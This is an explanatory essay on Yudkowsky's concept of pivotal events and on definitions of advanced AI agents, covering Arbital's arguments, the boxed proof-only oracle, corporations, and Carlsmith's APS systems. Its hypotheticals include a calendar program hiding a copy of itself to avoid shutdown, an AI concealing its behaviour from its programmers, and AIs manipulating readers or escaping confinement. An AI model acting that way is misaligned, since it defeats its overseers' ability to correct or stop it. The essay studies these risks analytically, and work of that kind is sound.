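# Properties of advanced AI agents that determine the outcome of pivotal events

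## What a pivotal event is

In AI alignment theory, a pivotal event settles humanity's long-term future or drastically changes its prospects, for better or worse. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and wrote much of his alignment theory on Arbital, an online encyclopedia. He uses it to identify the AI systems that need the most care, calling an AI agent "advanced" when it has enough cognitive capacity to cause a pivotal event. This raises the question of which properties let an agent take part in such an event and which determine its outcome.

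An AI agent is a system that pursues goals by acting, with little outside control over each step. Researchers have no agreed definition, as *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) acknowledges, but they usually refer to similar properties. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) lists autonomy (how far the system finishes tasks without further prompting), goal complexity (how well it breaks a large objective into steps and keeps at them over time) and action space (what its tools allow it to do). A program that is told to "find out why this website is slow and fix it", and then spends hours reading, editing and testing code, has much more of these properties than one that answers a single question and stops.

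Alignment is the problem of building AI systems so that running them leads to good outcomes. A superintelligence is a mind, presumably artificial, that far outperforms the best humans in practically every field. An existential catastrophe, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it, is an event that causes the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently destroys most of its potential. Human extinction is the obvious example. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, includes another example, a future in which a misaligned superintelligence takes control and keeps some humans around much as people now conserve giant pandas.

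### A billion years later

Arbital's *Pivotal act* requires a pivotal event to make a large difference a billion years later. Almost no events meet this test, since even wars, inventions and the fall of empires can matter enormously to everyone alive without having any effect that anyone could predict on that scale. The test only makes sense if a few events have permanent effects.

Extinction is plainly a pivotal event. Yudkowsky argues for the others in Arbital's *Value achievement dilemma*, where he credits himself and Bostrom with suggesting that intelligent life from Earth has two stable states, extinction and superintelligence. If it dies out, new intelligent life probably won't arise here. If it becomes superintelligent, it will presumably spread through the universe and stay superintelligent for as long as physics permits. Civilisation is bound to end up in one of these states. Yudkowsky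 adds that a sufficiently advanced mind would very likely keep its basic preferences, since changing them would tend to frustrate them, so the values a superintelligence starts with are likely to prevail in the far future.

Yudkowsky uses the term "value achievement dilemma" for the question of how life from Earth can achieve an acceptable share of its potential value. AI alignment is one part of that question. An engineered virus or a war fought with advanced nanotechnology could prevent life from achieving that value, while people with greatly enhanced intelligence might solve the alignment problem where ordinary researchers fail. Yudkowsky accepts that there are alternatives to building aligned AI, but he requires an alternative to be easier or safer than the easiest version of alignment that would still be pivotal, and its success to open a clear path to victory. Many proposals are harmless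 but fail the second requirement because they would not accomplish anything useful.

*Beyond Existential Risk* disputes part of this picture but largely agrees about persistence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, could enforce a constitution or a dictatorship indefinitely, even after humans died out. This is possible because digital agents can copy themselves exactly, keep backups in many places and reload an earlier version to check that their goals have not drifted.

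The disagreement is over whether possible futures divide into two kinds, excellent and nearly worthless. The paper argues that they probably don't, because different groups might settle different regions of space and run them by different values, so the total value could fall anywhere in between. "Win" and "loss" would then be the ends of a scale, and Yudkowsky's terms would fit less well. The concept of a pivotal event would still apply, because an event that permanently fixed the future at half its potential value would still make a very large difference a billion years later.

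### How the word changed

"Pivotal" originally covered both world-saving and world-destroying events, which was awkward because the people who used the word mostly wanted to talk about saving the world. Rob Bensinger, then a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, pointed out that the answer to "how hard do pivotal acts tend to be?" depends heavily on whether destroying the world counts, since destroying it looks much easier. In November 2021, with Yudkowsky's agreement, Bensinger edited the Arbital page so that "pivotal act" meant only the good kind, "existential catastrophe" meant the bad kind, and "astronomically significant event" covered both. "Pivotal event" became a deprecated term.

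This report still uses "pivotal event" in the older, neutral sense. Studying what makes an AI agent dangerous or useful at this scale requires one term for both good and bad events, and "astronomically significant event" is unwieldy. Bensinger himself thought the combined category useful for this purpose, because he expects AGI to bring the power to save the world and the power to destroy it at the same time. "Pivotal act" keeps its newer meaning of a good pivotal event that someone brings about on purpose.

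Academic philosophers independently arrived at a similar pair of concepts. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability. They called the opposite, an event after which there is much more expected value than before, an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escape. By their definition, the takeover is already a catastrophe because it removes most of the expected value. Losing the remaining chance would be a second catastrophe, while escaping would be a eucatastrophe. Their real example of a eucatastrophe is the origin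 of life, which nobody planned, whereas a pivotal act is something somebody has to do.

Usage kept changing after 2021. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) defined a "pivotal act" as a single world-changing act by a single person, institution or AI system, and proposed "pivotal process" for a change of the same size that many institutions make piece by piece. People still disagree about whether it is wise to think in terms of single events, and the neutral term "pivotal event" leaves that question open.

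### Why the definition is guarded

Taken literally, the billion-year test would count some trivial acts as pivotal. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the example of helping somebody cross the road. The delay changes who meets whom and which children they have, and a century later one of the people who would otherwise never have existed sets up a permanent dictatorship. Judged by its actual consequences, helping was an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks one could accept this odd verdict, because nobody could have foreseen the result and the opposite choice might equally have led to disaster. But her preferred definition avoids it by using expected value instead of actual results, since helping somebody cross the road doesn't predictably lead to catastrophe. As Grilo (2024) quotes the definition in a forum post that shares her title, an existential catastrophe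 brings about the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity.

Yudkowsky worried more about people arguing for their own projects than about accidents of history. He calls "pivotal" a guarded term, meaning one that people should refuse to stretch, because he expects them to have strong motives to stretch it. If a critic shows that a project matters less than its defenders thought, they will want to reply that it could still be relevant through some chain of possibilities.

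His main example is an academic seeking a grant. A funder who fears that advanced AI will wipe out humanity offers money for "AI safety". Making an AI safe when it is smarter than its makers is very hard, whereas a competent academic knows how to finish a paper on how robotic lorries will put drivers out of work. So the applicant justifies the lorry paper by arguing that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile to each other, and hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Each step might be true, but unemployment among lorry drivers is one small input among many into world economic growth, and growth is in turn only one input into peace.

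The guard's main rule, which Yudkowsky draws from this, is that a small contribution to a large pool with many other contributors does not count as pivotal, however good the pool is. He applies the rule to his own field too. His example is an AI confined so tightly that it can only output proofs of theorems chosen in advance, which a machine verifies and then discards. It would advance mathematics, and mathematics helps alignment research. But nobody has a plan that would save the world if only they knew that those particular theorems had proofs, so the AI would not be pivotal. If somebody found such a plan, he says, MIRI would reclassify the AI as a high priority. An AI that could turn human researchers into fast-running software would be different, because it would supply the only such researchers in existence.

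Yudkowsky concedes that this qualitative rule is a substitute for measurement, and that nobody would need it if there were solid numbers for how each project changes the odds. Without those numbers, the rule is a reasonable defence against a real temptation, although it can't be used to determine exactly how large a share of the pool is enough.

People have not kept to the definition very well. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, says that the term was written up on Arbital in 2015 and came into wide use in 2020 and 2021, and suggests that most people picked it up from context without reading the definition. They had begun to apply it to anything that would delay AGI by a few years or decades. One commenter replied that a delay can qualify if somebody has a second plan that turns the extra time into a lasting success, so a six-year delay is enough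 if the plan needs six years. A delay doesn't qualify if everyone is back in the same position when it ends.

### The deck of cards

Yudkowsky illustrates this with a deck of cards. The red aces are good superintelligences, the black aces are bad ones, and the many other cards are lesser AI systems. The dealer keeps turning over cards until an ace appears, or some other card that stops the dealing.

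He designed the picture to answer the argument that companies will build voice-operated assistants instead of general AI because consumers want them. A voice assistant is an ordinary card. Companies can build it, sell it and get rich, but the dealing continues because nothing about it prevents somebody from building a general AI later. The same holds for a program that plays great chess or trades shares, and no number of such cards changes the final outcome.

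Three kinds of card count as pivotal. The first is an ace, which ends the game. The second is a Joker that permanently keeps any ace from appearing, though this isn't necessarily good, since it rules out the red aces as well as the black. The third is a card that shifts the aces still in the deck from 10% red to 90% red. The game continues and could still end badly, but the player is now very likely to win instead of very likely to lose.

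A card that makes the dealing 1% faster or slower is not pivotal, and neither is one that adds or removes an ordinary card. The hardest case is a card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%. Yudkowsky calls it highly desirable but not pivotal, because it doesn't change the nature of the game.

Although Yudkowsky doesn't count a 1-point gain as pivotal, it is not small. If a red ace is worth everything and a black ace nothing, going from 50% to 51% raises the expected value of the future by one part in fifty. That is twenty times the threshold in *Beyond Existential Risk*, which proposes the label "grand challenge" for events where the surrounding decisions shift the future's expected value by one part in a thousand. "Not pivotal" therefore means that the best strategy is much the same after the card as before it, not that the gain isn't worth pursuing. Yudkowsky didn't say where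 the line falls between 1 point and 80. Forty cards worth 2 points each would add up to the same gain as one 80-point card, which gives critics of the whole approach grounds to object.

### Sorting the cases

The clearest example of a bad pivotal event comes from the paperclip maximiser, a well-known thought experiment in which people build an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI improves itself until humans can no longer control it, and converts everything it can reach into paperclips. This settles the fate of the accessible universe, so building the AI was both an existential catastrophe and a pivotal event.

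A cure for cancer is not a pivotal event. It would save millions of lives every year, but Arbital's verdict is "good for you, but it didn't resolve the alignment problem". Arbital treats a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, the same way. A mass malfunction in which robotic cars deliberately run people over in many places at once is not pivotal either, because humanity would carry on afterwards. The disaster may well influence how people develop AI, but the definition excludes events that only have some influence.

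Whether an event of a given kind is pivotal can depend on its size, as in the entries on human intelligence. An expensive treatment that adds the equivalent of 5 IQ points, and works unreliably on people who are already very clever, is not pivotal. A widely used gene therapy that raises everyone to at least the equivalent of 120 IQ is borderline. Enhancement that makes the best enhanced people qualitatively smarter than the smartest unenhanced person is a potential pivotal act, because those people might solve problems that nobody can solve now.

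The other borderline entry is a unified world government with a powerful regime for monitoring dangerous technologies. Arbital lists it without an argument, but one possible reason is that its effect depends on how long the monitoring lasts. If the monitoring permanently prevented anyone from building a superintelligence without permission, establishing the government would be a pivotal event, or close to it. If the government decayed after forty years, it would only have delayed the danger. Nobody could tell from the founding treaty which of these would happen.

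Whether it would be a good event is a separate matter, and *Beyond Existential Risk* has a case that pulls the two apart. Terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of human extinction this century. A strong world government would cut the risk to zero, but it would also make authoritarian control permanent and lower the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times. The paper splits the effect of any action *x*, compared with a baseline *b*, into two parts:

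(P*x* − P*b*) × K*b* + P*x* × (K*x* − K*b*)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. If K*b* is 100 and bioterrorism is the only risk, the first part, the gain in safety, is (1 − 0.99) × 100, or +1. The second, the loss in quality, is 1 × (95 − 100), or −5. The world government makes extinction less likely but lowers the future's overall expected value by 4 points.

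## Defining an advanced agent by what it could cause

Arbital describes an advanced agent as an "agent with enough cognitive capacity to cause an astronomically significant event, positive or negative". "Astronomically significant event" is Arbital's newer name for a pivotal event in the neutral sense.

Whether an agent is advanced depends on what it could do, so an AI able to end civilisation counts even if it only ever sorts invoices. Its power must also come from its cognitive abilities. A crude program in control of a nuclear arsenal could kill enormous numbers of people, but it isn't advanced, because it would need almost no cognitive capacity to do so. One reader of Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* overlooked this requirement and concluded that an advanced agent needn't be very smart, only able to affect the world a lot. The agent's goals don't matter, so an agent that would save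 everyone is as advanced as an equally able one that would kill everyone.

The rest of Arbital's sentence brings in goals and divides the properties worth studying into two kinds. Participation properties "might lead up to participation" in a pivotal event by helping an agent become able to cause one. Outcome properties affect the course the AI takes, and therefore whether the event goes well or badly.

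Skill in engineering is mostly a participation property, since it makes an AI more able to change the world, whatever its goals. A preference for staying switched on is mostly an outcome property. Some properties are both. An AI with a good model of human psychology can persuade and manipulate people, which helps it take part in large events. It can also work out that its programmers will alter it if they see behaviour they don't expect, which gives it a reason to hide what it would really do.

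### Are there one or two conditions?

Arbital also defines advanced AIs as those potent enough that "the safety paradigms for advanced agents become relevant" and that they "can be decisive in the big-picture scale of events". We can call these the safety condition and the decisiveness condition.

Arbital's *Advanced safety* gives some content to the safety condition, which looks circular because it mentions advanced agents. A method of building AI is "advanced-safe" if it works, or fails harmlessly, even when the AI becomes much smarter than its developers. Such an AI might know things they don't, search through more strategies than they can consider, gain power quickly, or become far more capable than it was when they tested it. Some problems, such as an AI deceiving its programmers, may be absent or milder in weaker systems, so practice with those systems might be poor preparation. An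 AI meets the safety condition once such problems begin to apply to it.

A commenter on *Advanced agent properties* asked whether an AI has to meet both conditions, and suspected that either should be enough. The article doesn't settle this. It presents the conditions as a pair, but then lists properties that might make an agent powerful enough for "1 and/or 2". The difference matters because it is easy to think of cases where an AI would meet only one of the conditions.

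A program that manages a small firm's calendar might work out that someone could switch off the server it runs on, leaving its work unfinished, and so hide a copy of itself in a backup folder. The program has strategic awareness, which means that its model of the world includes its own situation. It also has consequentialism, which here means choosing actions by predicting their consequences, not the ethical theory. Arbital treats strategic awareness together with consequentialism across many domains as the threshold at which designers may need to start thinking about off-switches. The program meets this threshold, but it is nowhere near decisive, since a technician finds the copy the next morning and deletes it.

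Suppose a narrow AI system designs proteins. It predicts how a chain of amino acids will fold, then uses this to find a chain that folds into a desired shape. This may be easier than predicting how natural proteins fold, because the system can use only shapes that fold predictably. It also solves enough engineering problems for its users to get from proteins to molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things molecule by molecule. Such machines could be powerful because parts that small would move very fast and atoms would provide an endless supply of perfect components. Arbital says that an AI with these abilities already has potentially pivotal capabilities, however badly it does at everything else. If such machines are possible, the system could be decisive even if it had no information about people or its own off-switch.

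The engine is a less clear example than the calendar program, for two reasons. One is that it might raise new safety problems. Arbital compares some solutions an AI might find to an air conditioner blueprint shown to someone from the 11th century, who couldn't tell what it was for. Users who build designs they can't understand are taking a risk even if the engine has no plans of its own. *Advanced safety* raises a similar concern about "flashes of domain-specific advancement", where a generally limited agent finds unexpectedly strong strategies in one field.

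The other reason is that the engine may not be an agent. It receives a request and returns a design, while people decide what to ask for and what to build. Arbital has a separate entry for "advanced nonagents", which are powerful programs that don't work by observing the world, acting on it, and observing the results. If the engine is one of these, its users caused the pivotal event, and their intentions are among the most important outcome properties.

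The commenter's "either" is the better rule for deciding when developers need new precautions, because both the calendar program and the engine need precautions that ordinary software doesn't. The capacity definition depends only on decisiveness, so it excludes the calendar program, even though the program has an outcome property that would matter a great deal in a stronger system. Arbital's own use of "advanced" varies. *Advanced safety* discusses an agent that is powerful enough to affect humanity's overall situation but that its makers know will not become advanced. This is close to a contradiction under the capacity definition, so "advanced" must refer to the safety condition there.

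### Why Yudkowsky leaves the term informal

Arbital gives no necessary and sufficient conditions for being advanced, because an AI could become powerful enough in several ways that needn't have anything in common. Requiring general intelligence would exclude the protein engine, and requiring engineering skill would exclude an AI that achieved its goals entirely by manipulating people.

Another commenter guessed that the aim was to avoid setting the bar so high that it excluded systems that need precautions, and asked why the article didn't then list several sufficient conditions and say that the list was incomplete. The article comes close to this. It says that a general superintelligence would have every property on the list. It also says that an AI would have any advanced property a human has if it were "efficient" relative to civilisation, meaning that people could never predict a mistake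 in its estimates or see a better strategy than the one it chose. But hardly anybody would dispute that an AI meeting either of these demanding conditions is advanced, and the systems that are hard to classify are much weaker.

Yudkowsky also keeps the definition informal because he wants the word to mean "AI we need to take seriously", however the AI works. He imagines a philosophy student who "proves" that no machine can be truly intelligent because machines are merely deterministic and mechanical. Yudkowsky replies that if the machine is building a Dyson sphere, an enormous structure around a star that collects its energy, he cares about what it is doing, not whether the student calls it "intelligent", "general" or an "agent".

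This is a good answer to a dispute about words, but not to someone who doubts that the machine could build a Dyson sphere. A critic might think that building one requires some component of intelligence that machines lack. Pointing to an imaginary sphere doesn't refute that claim, because the claim is about what machines can do.

The meaning of the informal term depends on the problem under discussion. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Sufficiently advanced Artificial Intelligence*, calls an AI sufficiently advanced when it is smart enough that people have to start thinking about a particular difficulty. If the difficulty is that an AI might resist being switched off, the AI has to know that it has an off-switch and that its other goals would be frustrated if somebody pressed the switch. The calendar program is sufficiently advanced for a discussion of off-switches but not for one of AIs that defeat armies.

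This flexibility also helps with a complaint in the comments on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*. A critic says the idea of a pivotal act leads people to divide a continuous range of systems into "strong" ones, which can perform such acts, and "weak" ones, which can't. People then apply the same division to everything else, assuming, for example, that a tool for understanding the inside of a weak system will be useless on a strong one. The capacity definition does invite this, because it sets a single threshold. A list of separate thresholds, which different AIs might cross in different orders, invites it much less.

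### Relevant agents and the proof-only oracle

Arbital's *Relevant powerful agent* describes a related notion that takes into account what an agent is allowed to do as well as its cognitive capacity. An agent is "relevant" if it is powerful enough to change the overall dilemma that life from Earth faces. It is irrelevant if it is too weak, or if the tasks that people authorise it to perform wouldn't change the situation much. An aligned AI is relevant if it is part of a plan that leads to a good outcome without depending on a miracle.

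An agent that could develop nanotechnology and shut down other AI projects would be relevant, provided its programmers could reasonably know that it was safe enough to authorise. Even if it were more intelligent, an agent permitted only to settle the Riemann Hypothesis would not be relevant unless the answer somehow transformed AI.

The most thorough test is the proof-only oracle, the previous section's example of a project that isn't pivotal. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* introduces it through an argument between two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, because this sounds safer than one that acts. Bob replies that it is safe only if its makers succeed in giving it the goal of doing nothing else. He adds that it is less useful than a "genie", an AI that carries out orders in the world, and that the lost usefulness wouldn't be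 worth it if the oracle were only 0.01% safer or 99.9% as difficult to build.

Alice adds restrictions. She puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, and runs the AI inside three layers of simulation without telling it about the hardware. Bob suggests that it could still manipulate the people who read its answers. Alice cuts the answers down to a few bits and controls when they arrive, so that the timing can't carry a message. She would only ask which of two policies is better for getting the world out of danger. Bob objects that even this answer could steer the future towards a hostile AI that the oracle has found a way to cooperate with.

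Alice's last version of the oracle only produces proofs, in standard set theory, of theorems that people have chosen beforehand. A checking machine reads each proof and outputs 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys it. Bob agrees that this might work but says the oracle is now useless. He says it might put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but MIRI's field would gain "maybe a week or a month", because most of the work there is thinking up the right theorems. If Alice lets the oracle suggest theorems, it can influence the design of future AIs, which makes it dangerous again.

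One commenter points out that the oracle is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a good SAT solver, a program that checks whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a set of logical conditions. Bob's challenge then becomes more concrete, which is to say what someone would ask a vastly better SAT solver in order to save the world.

*Provably safe systems* (2023) offers a possible answer, which is to require AI systems to supply mathematical proofs that their recommended actions are safe. Cheap, reliable hardware can check such a proof, and the check is valid even if the AI that wrote the proof is misaligned. The oracle would have something pivotal to prove if people could state, as a theorem, that a system powerful enough to protect the world can't do anything catastrophic.

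Meeting that condition is most of the difficulty. The paper holds that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough to define the guardrails, but Bob could reply that the oracle can't do this part for them. A proof also covers only what is in its theorem, so a harm nobody thought to include could still happen. The proposal makes the oracle more interesting but not yet relevant, because by Arbital's standard it isn't enough to hope that somebody else will come up with the right theorem after the oracle exists.

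The oracle also shows the difference between "relevant" and "advanced". The mind inside the box might be a superintelligence with enough cognitive capacity to cause a pivotal event but no opportunity to use it. It would then be an advanced agent inside an irrelevant system. It still makes sense to call it advanced, because a permission only restricts an agent that respects it or can't get around it. If the box leaked, nobody could tell from the list of authorised tasks how much the agent could do. Arbital lists as an open problem whether a restricted AI could be both safe and useful.

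### Is a large corporation an advanced agent?

Corporations are a useful test because they are real, powerful and not quite like people. The video transcript *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* says they are "pretty much" agents in the relevant way, since they seem to make decisions and act in the world to achieve goals.

Corporations also have many of the properties on Yudkowsky's list. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* credits them with general intelligence, consequentialism across domains and strategic awareness because they consist of people, and notes that they can model people realistically and try to deceive them. They are far better than any individual at work that can be divided among many people. Boeing, for example, can design a much better airliner than any one of its engineers.

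Corporations gain much less on work that can't be divided among people. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could have picked its best Go player, but it probably wouldn't have played much better than that player alone. The chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against "the World". According to Arbital, corporate strategy is more like Go than like designing airliners, and corporations are usually worse strategists than their cleverest employee. They don't think faster than their employees, and they can't redesign their employees' brains. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* calls them superintelligent only in a limited sense. They come closest to what Bostrom calls "collective superintelligence", but he reserves that term for systems much more powerful than any existing human group.

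A corporation also has to deal with rivals, governments, trading partners and public opinion, and its managers have interests of their own. Arbital gives the example of a company that assassinates a rival's chief executive. The people who risked prison would receive only part of the benefit, which is one reason companies rarely do such things.

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, by Katja Grace, turns the comparison into an objection by replacing "AI" with "corporation" throughout the usual argument that AI will destroy humanity. Corporations pursue goals that don't match humanity's and are much more capable than individuals, so by the same reasoning it seems that they should take control of the future. People worry about corporations, but few expect this. Grace concludes that the argument must include whatever makes corporations less dangerous, such as their dependence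 on people or their limited intelligence and coherence. This seems right, and *Corporations vs. superintelligences* tries to supply the missing part. It argues that a paperclip maximiser could think much faster, improve its own algorithms and run perfectly cooperative copies of itself, and might therefore gain a large enough advantage that it no longer needed to bargain with anyone.

*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* replies that Grace chose the wrong organisations. The governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company, and governments have built nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them many times. Companies might look more dangerous if governments let them have arsenals too. The post leaves open whether the record of governments supports or undermines the argument about AI.

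Taken literally, the capacity definition has the awkward result that an AI developer able to build a superintelligence is already an advanced agent. If building the paperclip maximiser was a pivotal event, then the company that built it caused that event using its engineers' cognitive capacity. The definition could be restricted to AIs, but it seems better to accept the result and look at the company's properties. The company could start the event, but it would lack the speed, coherence and strategic ability to control what happened next, which are the properties that make a misaligned superintelligence so hard to stop.

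### Can anyone tell beforehand?

Defining an advanced agent by what it could cause seems to have an obvious flaw, because nobody can confirm that an AI was able to cause a pivotal event until it has caused one. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that even testing whether an advanced agent poses an existential risk in a real environment could do irreversible harm.

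The definition could also become circular. Saying that an AI could cause a pivotal event because it is an advanced agent only restates the definition.

The best reply to the charge of circularity is that people commonly use definitions of this form. A rope has a breaking load before it breaks, and an engineer can estimate that load from the rope's material and thickness. Similarly, the definition gives the meaning of "advanced", and people are supposed to use the list of properties to identify which AIs are advanced. This isn't circular because each item on the list is a claim that could be false, for example that strategic awareness together with consequentialism leads an AI to resist being switched off.

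Engineers can estimate the strength of a rope because they have broken many similar ropes, but nobody has watched a series of AIs take over the world and noted which abilities they had. Claims about participation properties therefore depend mostly on theory and on analogies with human history. Outcome properties are easier to study because a weak system like the calendar program can have them, and people can safely observe it trying to avoid being switched off. However, *Advanced safety* warns that a stronger system might behave differently.

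Yudkowsky accepts part of the objection. Arbital says that the properties are not meant as "observational thresholds" for when society should first think about a problem, and that people may need to have solved an alignment problem by the time an AI acquires the property that causes it. This position is consistent, but it means the definition can't serve as an alarm, because a regulator who waited for proof that a system was advanced would get it only once the event the regulation was meant to prevent had happened.

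### How the threshold moves

The other serious objection is that an AI's ability to change the world depends on its surroundings, including who is trying to stop it and what tools they have. The same AI could therefore be decisive in one year and unremarkable a few years later. AI Impacts makes this point about "human-level" ability, which it calls a moving target. An AI agent that made art would have been much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one of late 2022, who had AI tools too.

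Power also depends on what society lets an agent do. A person alive today has far more power than a Stone Age genius, mostly because other people supply knowledge and cooperation, and that power varies enormously depending on whether the person is a citizen, an employee or a president. Grace adds that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann. AIs with slightly more combined ability than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but AIs with the combined ability of a million present-day civilisations probably could. The capacity definition considers one agent at a time, so it could miss a population of AIs that is decisive only as a group.

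Arbital already accounts for some of this by dividing its properties into absolute and relative ones. Strategic awareness has an absolute threshold, because whether an AI knows that it has an off-switch doesn't depend on how clever people are. The ability to think of strategies that people can't is relative, since it depends on the people. The objection doesn't apply to absolute properties, but Arbital classifies too many properties as absolute. It includes nanotechnology and self-replicating infrastructure, though these are decisive only for an agent whose rivals lack them. Its own discussion describes the important thing as a technological advantage, which is relative.

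A stronger reply is that a sufficiently superior mind could overcome almost any bad starting position. A superhuman Go player might beat the world champion despite giving them a two-stone head start. Arbital suggests that a powerful enough AI might similarly talk its way out of confinement, take over the stock market in a month starting with $1,000, or defeat the world's armed forces in 72 hours using a machine for making proteins. If so, changes in the world's defences would make little difference to what such an AI could do. But the analogy doesn't show that any such AI is possible, and it is limited because Go players can't refuse to play, change the rules or unplug the opponent during a game.

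Whether a less extreme agent counts as advanced depends on its surroundings, so it makes sense to state which surroundings a claim assumes. One example on Arbital is a leading AI project whose nearest rival is two months behind. If the project's AI begins to improve itself very quickly, the two-month lead could become enormous, and the AI would be an advanced agent. If the same AI appeared a year later, when several rivals had better ones, it might be unable to cause a pivotal event.

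## Other ways to define powerful AI

Applying the capacity definition requires judging an AI's situation as well as the AI itself. Other definitions use criteria that are easier to determine, such as the range of subjects an AI can learn, how it plans, or how much computing its makers used to train it. Each definition covers a somewhat different set of systems.

### AGI and superintelligence

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in a 2007 book of that name, at the suggestion of Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. An IBM explainer quotes Goertzel's description of an AGI as a system that could "solve general problems in a non-domain-restricted way", as a human can.

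Arbital defines AGI as AI with the same sort of generality that lets humans learn about many more kinds of things than chimpanzees can. A bee can build a hive and a beaver can build a dam, but neither can look at the other's work and figure out how to build a stronger dam with a honeycomb structure.

Both definitions are about breadth, although people often use "AGI" to mean an AI about as clever as a person. Another Arbital page, *General intelligence*, explains why an AI could be general without being human-level. Evolution gave humans special support for running, throwing stones and outwitting each other. An AI without that support might be worse than people at most things and still be able to learn any subject.

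"Human-level" is not much clearer. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), describes people using it to mean an AI that is in some general sense as intelligent as a human, an AI that can do anything a given human can do, or a level of automation at which machines do roughly any job better and more cheaply than workers. He prefers the last meaning. He also complains that the usual contrast between "general" and "narrow" AI mixes up the ability to learn tasks with the ability to perform them, and that some people use "AGI" to mean just "the big AI thing".

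Breadth matters to pivotal events because an AI that can learn anything might learn that it has an off-switch, or how to build weapons, without anyone planning it. But an AGI that learned slowly and badly could be harmless, and a narrow system like the protein-design engine could still be decisive.

Superintelligence is a much higher standard. Arbital's *Superintelligent* traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. It defines a superintelligence as something that, in every cognitive domain, is either significantly better than all humans or as good as possible. The definition includes the second option because in some games, like noughts and crosses, a competent human can always force a draw. Bostrom's definition in *Superintelligence* (2014) is slightly weaker. As Carlsmith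 quotes it, a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

This standard has the advantage that it leads to predictions. Suppose somebody claims that a superintelligence with goals *U* would follow a strategy π₀, and a human can think of another strategy π₁ that seems to serve those goals better:

E[*U* | π₀] < E[*U* | π₁]

E stands for expected value, so the formula means that π₀ would achieve less on average. Arbital concludes that the superintelligence very probably won't follow π₀, because it would have thought of π₁ too. It might not follow π₁ either, since there could be something better. This rules out stories in which a superintelligence loses because it overlooked an obvious move. It doesn't make the superintelligence all-powerful. Arbital compares a superintelligence to a supernova, which isn't infinitely hot but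 is too hot to walk into in a flame-retardant suit.

Superintelligence is a poor dividing line, however, because much weaker systems could also cause a pivotal event. According to Arbital, most alignment problems should also appear before superintelligence, so the assumption of superintelligence is "usually sufficient but will rarely be necessary" to produce them.

### Transformative AI and decisive strategic advantage

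In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, instead defined "transformative AI" by its effects, as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. This definition covers a single highly intelligent machine as well as millions of simple programs that together do most of the world's office work, and applying it doesn't require deciding whether any of them is intelligent or an agent.

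The definition suits someone who wants to know how much AI will change the world, but a transformation needn't be pivotal in Yudkowsky's sense. Office programs could make everyone ten times richer while people went on building more powerful AI as before. Carlsmith also objects that the transformation is "the result, not the cause". AI that disempowered all of humanity would be transformative, but forecasting whether this will happen requires knowing what sort of AI could do it.

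One advantage of defining powerful AI by its capacities is that the definition can apply to a system before it uses them, whereas AI is transformative only once it has transformed something.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as technological and other advantages over rivals that are large enough to let their holder achieve complete world domination. An AI could have such an advantage, but so could a government or a company. The holder could presumably cause a pivotal event, and would also have a good chance of controlling what happened afterwards.

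But an agent could cause a pivotal event without having a decisive strategic advantage. One that could release a deadly enough engineered virus might end civilisation even if it could not rule it. People could also lose control of the future without any single agent gaining it. Carlsmith points out that no one human or institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees are at humanity's mercy. Similarly, many AI systems of similar ability might compete and bargain with each other while leaving people out. If these systems were all seeking power in unintended ways and drove most of the world's scientific and economic growth, he thinks humanity's position would be "tenuous", however the systems had reached that point.

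### Carlsmith's APS systems

Carlsmith wanted a definition that would cover the AI systems most likely to take power from people without requiring a superintelligence or a single dominant machine. He calls them APS systems, after the three properties they combine:

- **Advanced capability.** They outperform the best humans on some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world when done at an advanced level. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy.
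- **Agentic planning.** They pursue objectives by making plans and carrying them out, and they use models of the world to do so.
- **Strategic awareness.** The models they plan with represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real world.

Any one powerful skill could be enough for advanced capability, and several smaller programs working together can count as one system. Carlsmith admits that the standard is imprecise, because the tasks that bring power vary with society and technology. He accepts this because he knows of no good capability threshold both necessary and sufficient for danger, and doubts that there is one. He therefore chose a low threshold that would include some systems that aren't very threatening, even collectively. Superintelligence has the opposite problem, because its threshold is so high that it excludes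 systems that could be dangerous.

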